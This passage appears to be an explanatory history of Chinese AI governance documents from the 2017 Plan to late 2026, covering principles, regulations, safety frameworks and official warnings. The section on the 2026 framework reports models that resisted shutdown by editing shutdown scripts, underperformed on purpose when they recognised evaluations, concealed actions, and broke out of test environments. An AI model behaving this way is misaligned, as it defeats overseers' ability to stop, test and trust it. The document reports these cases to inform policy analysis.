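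Liu Lu and colleagues were clearer than the 2017 Plan about the "legal subject" of AI. Under existing civil law, they wrote, a smart device is something people own and control, and it does not meet the conditions for being a legal subject. They still wanted rules made quickly on who pays when a driverless car crashes and who owns what an AI creates. They also asked whether a machine that drives, practises law or diagnoses patients should need a licence, as a person does.

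They found that existing Chinese policy leaned towards promoting industry in general and lacked guidance for particular technical fields. They proposed combining national guidance, local resources and technical standards. They added that research on ethics in information engineering, and its supervision, were still at a transitional stage.

They proposed widening supervision in stages, starting with faults in the technology, such as unexplained decisions, then covering conduct online, and finally AI's effects on society as a whole, including lethal autonomous weapons. They also proposed ethics committees at national, industry and institutional level, with members from law, industry and social groups as well as engineering. But they warned that setting up a committee was not enough, and pointed to an international company whose advisory council had drawn public objections over its membership.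 They wanted public debate to be open to experts, investors and ordinary people, partly because a closed discussion might misjudge the risks.

Other proposals served industry more directly. The authors feared that strict laws would discourage start-ups, and recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out new products under simplified rules as long as the risks stay controllable. They listed a first-mover advantage for Chinese technology among the benefits. They also argued that helping to write international rules would win more opportunities for Chinese companies. Development was still a main reason for governance four years after the 2017 Plan, although Liu Lu and colleagues had much more to say about the people whom AI might harm.

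*Ethical Principles and Governance Technology Development of AI in China* (Wu, Huang and Gong, 2020), published in the Academy's journal *Engineering*, surveyed ways for engineers to put such principles into practice. Huang Tiejun was again a co-author. The paper matched widely shared principles to techniques such as federated learning, which trains a model across several institutions without pooling their data, and formal verification, which uses mathematics to prove that a model meets a specification for every possible input. Formal verification was not yet practical for modern deep-learning systems. Chinese researchers were strong in some areas, and a Tsinghua University team had won both the attack and defence tracks of a 2017 competition on inputs designed to mislead AI systems.

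According to Wu Wenjun and colleagues, Chinese companies needed to do more to turn methods for explaining AI into open tools, and few Chinese AI researchers knew of the main international conference on fairness. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers in China mostly worked separately. Their survey ends with five recommendations: agreement on principles across countries and disciplines, more joint research, development platforms with built-in ethics tools, a set of test cases with clear social importance, and ethics education for everyone involved.

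### Official standing and influence

All these papers carry their authors' names and do not state the Academy's position. In a single issue, the Academy published both the view that harm from independent machines was a distant assumption and the warning that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default. But it chose the subject of the 2019 project, paid for it and published the results, so it evidently considered the risks worth studying. It also supported a separate consulting project on the ethics of engineering (2019-XZ-46), which the ethics paper lists as a source of funding.

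The same caution applies to a more recent interview with Academy member Wu Hequan, China Daily's *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), which the Academy reposted on its English website in March 2026. Wu warned that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by using software tools and other models, may absorb false information, exceed their authority or give hackers a way into everything the agents can access. He proposed permissions that become stricter as the stakes rise, complete records of what an agent does, and common standards for agents that work together. He also suggested that users could have an agent propose a plan and then make the decision themselves.

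Wu Hequan wanted people to keep the final decision to reduce risk, even when an agent can act alone, whereas Zheng and colleagues had based their argument on competence. But he also recommended starting agents on simple, low-risk tasks and widening their authority as trust grows. That works for an agent whose mistakes are unintentional, but if an AI can recognise a trial period, it means trusting the AI because of its early good behaviour, an inference Liu Yuqing and colleagues had rejected five years earlier.

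Huang's stated views on slowing AI development also changed considerably in later years. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he signed the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause on models larger than GPT-4. In a mid-2025 interview, he said he preferred speeding up work on defences to slowing down work on AI. His institute has not been a major producer of safety research, according to the same essay.

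The evidence that the studies changed policy is circumstantial. Gao and Huang had a channel to the government as members of Pan's committee, but that does not show that anyone took their advice. In the case of ethics committees, the order of events suggests that policy influenced the researchers. Liu Lu and colleagues reported that the authorities had approved a plan for a national committee on the ethics of science and technology in July 2019, two years before their paper recommended building up such bodies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that China began to talk more concretely about catastrophic risks from the most advanced AI, but this happened well after the AGI paper. By then ChatGPT had changed the discussion worldwide, so it is hard to credit the shift to a paper from 2021.

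## Later governance documents compared with the 2017 Plan, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019, three months after the Academy launched its *anquan* project, an expert committee that MOST had set up published eight principles for "responsible AI" (the 2019 Principles). Chinese bodies later issued norms, binding rules and safety frameworks, which can be compared with the 2017 Plan's promises. Some of these documents cite the Plan or borrow its wording, while others only address the same topics.

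### The 2019 Principles

Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chaired the committee. *Principles set to regulate AI research, applications* (Zhang, 2019) reports that the committee's members were AI and public policy experts from universities and research institutes. Experts told Zhang that the principles would be an "instructive framework" for scientists and lawmakers. The principles have no legal force, set no penalties and name no enforcement body. AGORA's database entry, *Governance Principles for a New Generation of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), describes them as "aspirational". It also lists the central government as the enacting body, which overstates their standing, since only the committee signed them.

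The eight principles are harmony and friendliness, fairness and justice, inclusivity and sharing, respect for privacy, safety and controllability, shared responsibility, open collaboration, and agile governance.

The committee did not cite the 2017 Plan but clearly worked from it. The preamble in DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) begins by listing three features of the new stage of AI: cross-domain integration, human-machine cooperation and swarm intelligence. All three come, in the same order, from a list of five in part I of the Plan, without the other two, deep learning and autonomous control. The next sentence describes AI as "profoundly changing the life of human society and changing the world", which is the Plan's opening sentence changed from the future tense to the present. The fifth principle also repeats the Plan's promise of capabilities for *anquan* assessment and control, but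 omits the 2025 deadline.

| Subject | 2017 Plan | 2019 Principles |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Research on protecting it; heavier penalties for invading it | Rights to know and to choose; ways to withdraw permission |
| Bias and fairness | Absent from the passages on risk | Remove bias from data, design and use |
| Explainability | One of the things for tests to measure | Improve it, and make systems open to audit |
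| Accountability | Traceability; duties for developers and regulators | Duties for developers, users and beneficiaries; notice of risks |
| Jobs | Research, retraining and lifelong learning | No direct mention |
| Human rights | Absent from the passages on risk | Respect for them is a premise of AI development |
| Misuse | Heavier penalties for misusing data | Avoid misuse; prohibit abuse and malicious use |
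| International cooperation | Joint research and work on common rules | A consensus framework that respects each country's approach |
| More advanced AI | Forecasting of the technology; research on "robot alienation" | Continued research on its potential risks |

Unlike the 2017 Plan, the eight principles cover bias and human rights and include a warning about data and platform monopolies. But human rights appear in the same clause as the *anquan* of society, and none of the principles mentions the police, whose use of biometric recognition the Plan had promoted.

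The clearest omission is the Plan's pledge to study AI's effect on employment, which was prominent enough for Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017) to report. The committee wrote only that AI should help disadvantaged groups adapt. It also left out the "legal subject" of AI, *anquan* certification, the national test platform and heavier penalties. An advisory committee could not have ordered any of these, so their absence is weak evidence that the government had given them up.

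### Agile governance and development-first

The eighth principle is agile governance, which means revising rules continually as a technology changes. In DigiChina's translation, it begins with respect for the "natural laws" of AI development and calls for finding and resolving risks while promoting innovation. The English version published under the committee's name, *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019), is more cautious and calls for "high vigilance", which has no counterpart in DigiChina's text. It also refers to a better "balance" between development and governance, where DigiChina uses "coordinate".

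The difference matters because a balance implies that one side may have to give way. The Plan's approach was already to coordinate encouragement and regulation. Like the Plan's drafters, the committee did not say which should take priority when the two conflicted. Li Renhan, a committee member, told Zhang that supervision should "leave room for exploration and growth".

Seven years later, the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), from the standards body National Technical Committee 260 on Cybersecurity (TC260), was more explicit. It gives development and safety equal weight, then in the same sentence calls innovation in AI the "first priority" (第一要务). Agile governance now means oversight that "runs alongside" (随行伴跑) the technology, and one reason given for controlling risks promptly is to better support innovation.

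On this evidence, agile governance still put development first, but TC260 added a limit that the 2017 Plan lacked. It gives developers tolerance and regulatory sandboxes, but requires prompt action on risks to the public's rights, national security or human survival.

### What existed by the end of 2020

The Plan promised the first ethical norms, policies and regulations "in some fields" by 2020. The 2019 Principles minimally met the ethical part of that promise, but regulations are harder to find. Matt Sheehan, a specialist on Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, listed the main national documents on AI governance in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023). The only one he lists between the Principles and the end of 2020 is a Communist Party outline of 7 December 2020, which called for measures on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes but did not set rules itself.

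Sheehan left out local regulations, including those on self-driving vehicles, and broader laws that also affect AI. He later wrote in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (2024) that regulators took stopgap measures on particular applications between 2017 and 2020. The phrase "some fields" is vague enough to cover these measures, so the government could narrowly claim to have kept its promise.

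The Plan called for a code of conduct for AI developers but set no separate date for it. The code was released on 25 September 2021. According to CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021), the same expert committee wrote that its norms "thoroughly" implement the Plan and put the 2019 Principles into effect in detail. This is the best-documented case of a later document deriving from the Plan, because the drafters said so themselves.

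The Ethical Norms cover more people than the Plan had proposed, applying to those who manage, supply and use AI as well as those who develop it. They set six basic requirements and 18 specific ones. People must be able to refuse an AI service, and to leave an interaction or shut down a system at any time, so that AI is "always under human control". The committee also made humans ultimately responsible for AI. This makes it hard to treat a machine as a "legal subject", although an ethical norm cannot settle a question of civil law.

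The clause on human control was unusual at the time. An analyst quoted by the China Media Project said that before ChatGPT, MOST was the only part of the government to mention losing control of AI. But the committee did not explain how people would keep the ability to shut a system down, though Liu Yuqing and colleagues had doubted that ability in their AGI paper three months earlier. It also set no punishments, as CSET observed, whereas the Plan had called for heavier penalties for ethics violations.

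### Binding rules from the internet regulator

The Plan had prioritized safety regulations for self-driving cars and service robots, but China's first detailed, binding national rules on AI covered apps and online content. On 31 December 2021 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, and three other bodies signed provisions on recommendation algorithms, which choose what each user sees. Provisions on "deep synthesis", meaning text, images, sound and video made or altered by AI, followed on 25 November 2022, five days before the release of ChatGPT. Neither MOST nor the Academy signed either set of provisions.

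Sheehan traced the terms and requirements in the finished texts back through earlier documents and state media. He found that both sets of rules began with the party's concern about online content. The news app Toutiao used algorithms to choose stories, which threatened the party's control over what people read. Face-swap videos then drew officials' attention to deepfakes.

Sheehan concluded that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and companies had shaped the rules, which were not edicts from the top leadership. In 2020 a magazine article described how delivery companies' algorithms endangered their riders, and within a year the public outcry led to added provisions on pay and rest for workers scheduled by algorithms. Technology companies persuaded regulators to write "deep synthesis" instead of the more alarming "deepfakes".

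The provisions on recommendation algorithms resemble the Plan in places. Developers whose algorithms can sway public opinion must register them with the government and carry out their own *anquan* assessments. Users can ask for an explanation when an algorithm has a major effect on their rights, so explainability became a public entitlement as well as an item in a technical test. But the provisions do not use the term "artificial intelligence", and Sheehan explains their origin without relying on the Plan.

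Sheehan's method is better at finding where an idea entered policy than at explaining why officials were ready to regulate AI at all. The Plan's timetable may have helped make them ready. Sheehan included the Plan in his list of governance documents and noted its timetable. MERICS dates the government's stated intention to deal with AI ethics from the Plan. It is reasonable to credit the Plan with putting AI regulation on the official agenda, but there is little evidence that it shaped what the CAC's rules require.

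On 11 April 2023 the CAC published draft measures on generative AI that would have required both training data and generated content to be "true and accurate", a standard Sheehan thought chatbots might not be able to meet. The final Interim Measures, released that July, were much less restrictive. With these measures, China had binding rules on several uses of AI well before the Plan's 2025 deadline.

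The division of labour was already visible in January 2022, when the Carnegie Endowment found that the CAC had made the strongest moves in AI governance, while MOST handled ethical principles and ethics review boards. A third body, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, was developing tools to test and certify "trustworthy AI". This work was closer to the certification the Plan had called for than anything from MOST or the CAC at that time.

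### Assessing hazards

The Plan called for assessing AI's potential harms and benefits, and promised capabilities for *anquan* assessment and control by 2025. Chinese bodies approached this by reviewing research and by classifying the risks of AI systems.

In July 2021 the Ministry of Science and Technology released a draft of *Guiding Opinions on Strengthening the Governance of Science and Technology Ethics*, which CSET translated. The draft called for ethics reviews of research that might endanger human life, social stability, privacy or the environment. The party's Central Committee and the State Council issued the final opinions in March 2022 and, according to Sheehan, named AI as one of three areas of particular concern, along with medicine and the life sciences. Trial measures for ethics review followed in 2023. They set out a procedure for the hazard assessment that the Plan had called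 for, but the policy covers science as a whole, and much of it would probably exist even if the Plan had never mentioned ethics.

TC260 took the second approach. It released its first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024. According to the introduction in SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), the framework aims to carry out China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A second version followed on 15 September 2025. Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, described the change as a move from a fixed list of risks to governance over a system's whole life cycle. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about abuse of open-source models and loss of control, alongside the party's continuing focus on information content.

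That revision arrived in time for the 2025 deadline, but classifying risks is only part of being able to assess and control them. The frameworks are also only guidance. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview reposted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can still use the latest one as a yardstick for judging companies.

In September 2026, Wang Zhiwei, an official at the CAC's technical centre, told reporters that China urgently needed routine professional testing for contaminated training data, hidden backdoors in open-source components and weak safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). By that account, the state had not fully met its 2025 promise on assessment nine months after the deadline.

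#### Loss of control in the 2026 framework

TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026. The preface says that AI has begun to improve itself recursively, and warns that the pace and direction of its progress may go beyond what people can foresee or control. One of the five governing principles is about preventing loss of control, a risk that the Plan's list of uncertainties did not include.

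The framework also cites reported cases of models that refused to stop after a user told them to shut down, and altered or disabled the shutdown script so that they could continue a task. Other models reportedly recognised that they were being evaluated, then performed worse on purpose or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of a test environment and into real external systems to improve their scores. TC260, a standards body working under the CAC's guidance, concluded that such behaviour challenges both the validity of safety evaluations and people's ability to interrupt a system. Liu Yuqing and colleagues had already doubted such evaluations for AGI in 2021.

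The framework also lists foreign export controls on chips and software as an *anquan* risk. It therefore covers both the older concern about dependence on other countries and the newer one about models that do not follow instructions.

None of this shows that the later documents descend from the Academy's paper or the Plan. The announcement in 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) presents the series as carrying out the Global AI Governance Initiative and does not mention the Plan. The wording of version 3.0 comes from a more recent source, a July 2026 speech by Xi Jinping that the party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, quoted two months after the framework's release. The framework's opening sentence, about AI innovation entering an unprecedentedly active period, appears in the speech, and its guiding principle, to strengthen awareness of risk and ensure safety and controllability, is one of the speech's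 four points. Xi's sentence also mentions human-machine cooperation and cross-domain integration, which are both on the Plan's list of features, but those phrases had become common over nine years of official use.

### The law and official warnings in late 2026

The Plan's other goal for 2025 was a first "system" of laws, ethical norms and policies. By the end of that year, China had the CAC's rules, the Ethical Norms and an amended Cybersecurity Law. The legislature passed the amendments in October 2025, and they took effect on 1 January 2026. They added an article that supports AI research and computing infrastructure and calls for better ethical norms, risk monitoring and safety supervision. Together, the rules, norms and amended law could count as a first system in the Plan's loose sense.

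China still had no general AI law in November 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). On 3 November Wang Ruomeng, an official at the National Development and Reform Commission, said the country would speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation on AI and build the framework of a legal system for it. Wang also promised more rules on data, computing power, algorithms and important applications, along with safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI. Ten months after the 2017 Plan's deadline, the commission, which had helped to draft the Plan, still described much of the legal structure as work to be done and gave no date for the law.

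*Qiushi* published the bluntest official warning on 16 November. *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026), credited to Qing Yuan, stated that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and risks to human survival might even appear. A shorter article on the journal's website, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), repeated the passage on 27 November.

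In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The same post warns that some people may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers understand the key term as a looser "intelligence burst". The stronger translation fits the context better, because Qing had already described advanced agents as continually evolving on their own. The essay is also less likely to reflect only the journal's view, because TC260's framework had referred to recursive self-improvement and risks to human survival two months earlier.

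Qing's recommendations are more conventional than the warning. They include safety red lines and human control of AI at all times, but also room for industry to experiment. Qing did not call for slower development. Qing proposed that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, to build trust.
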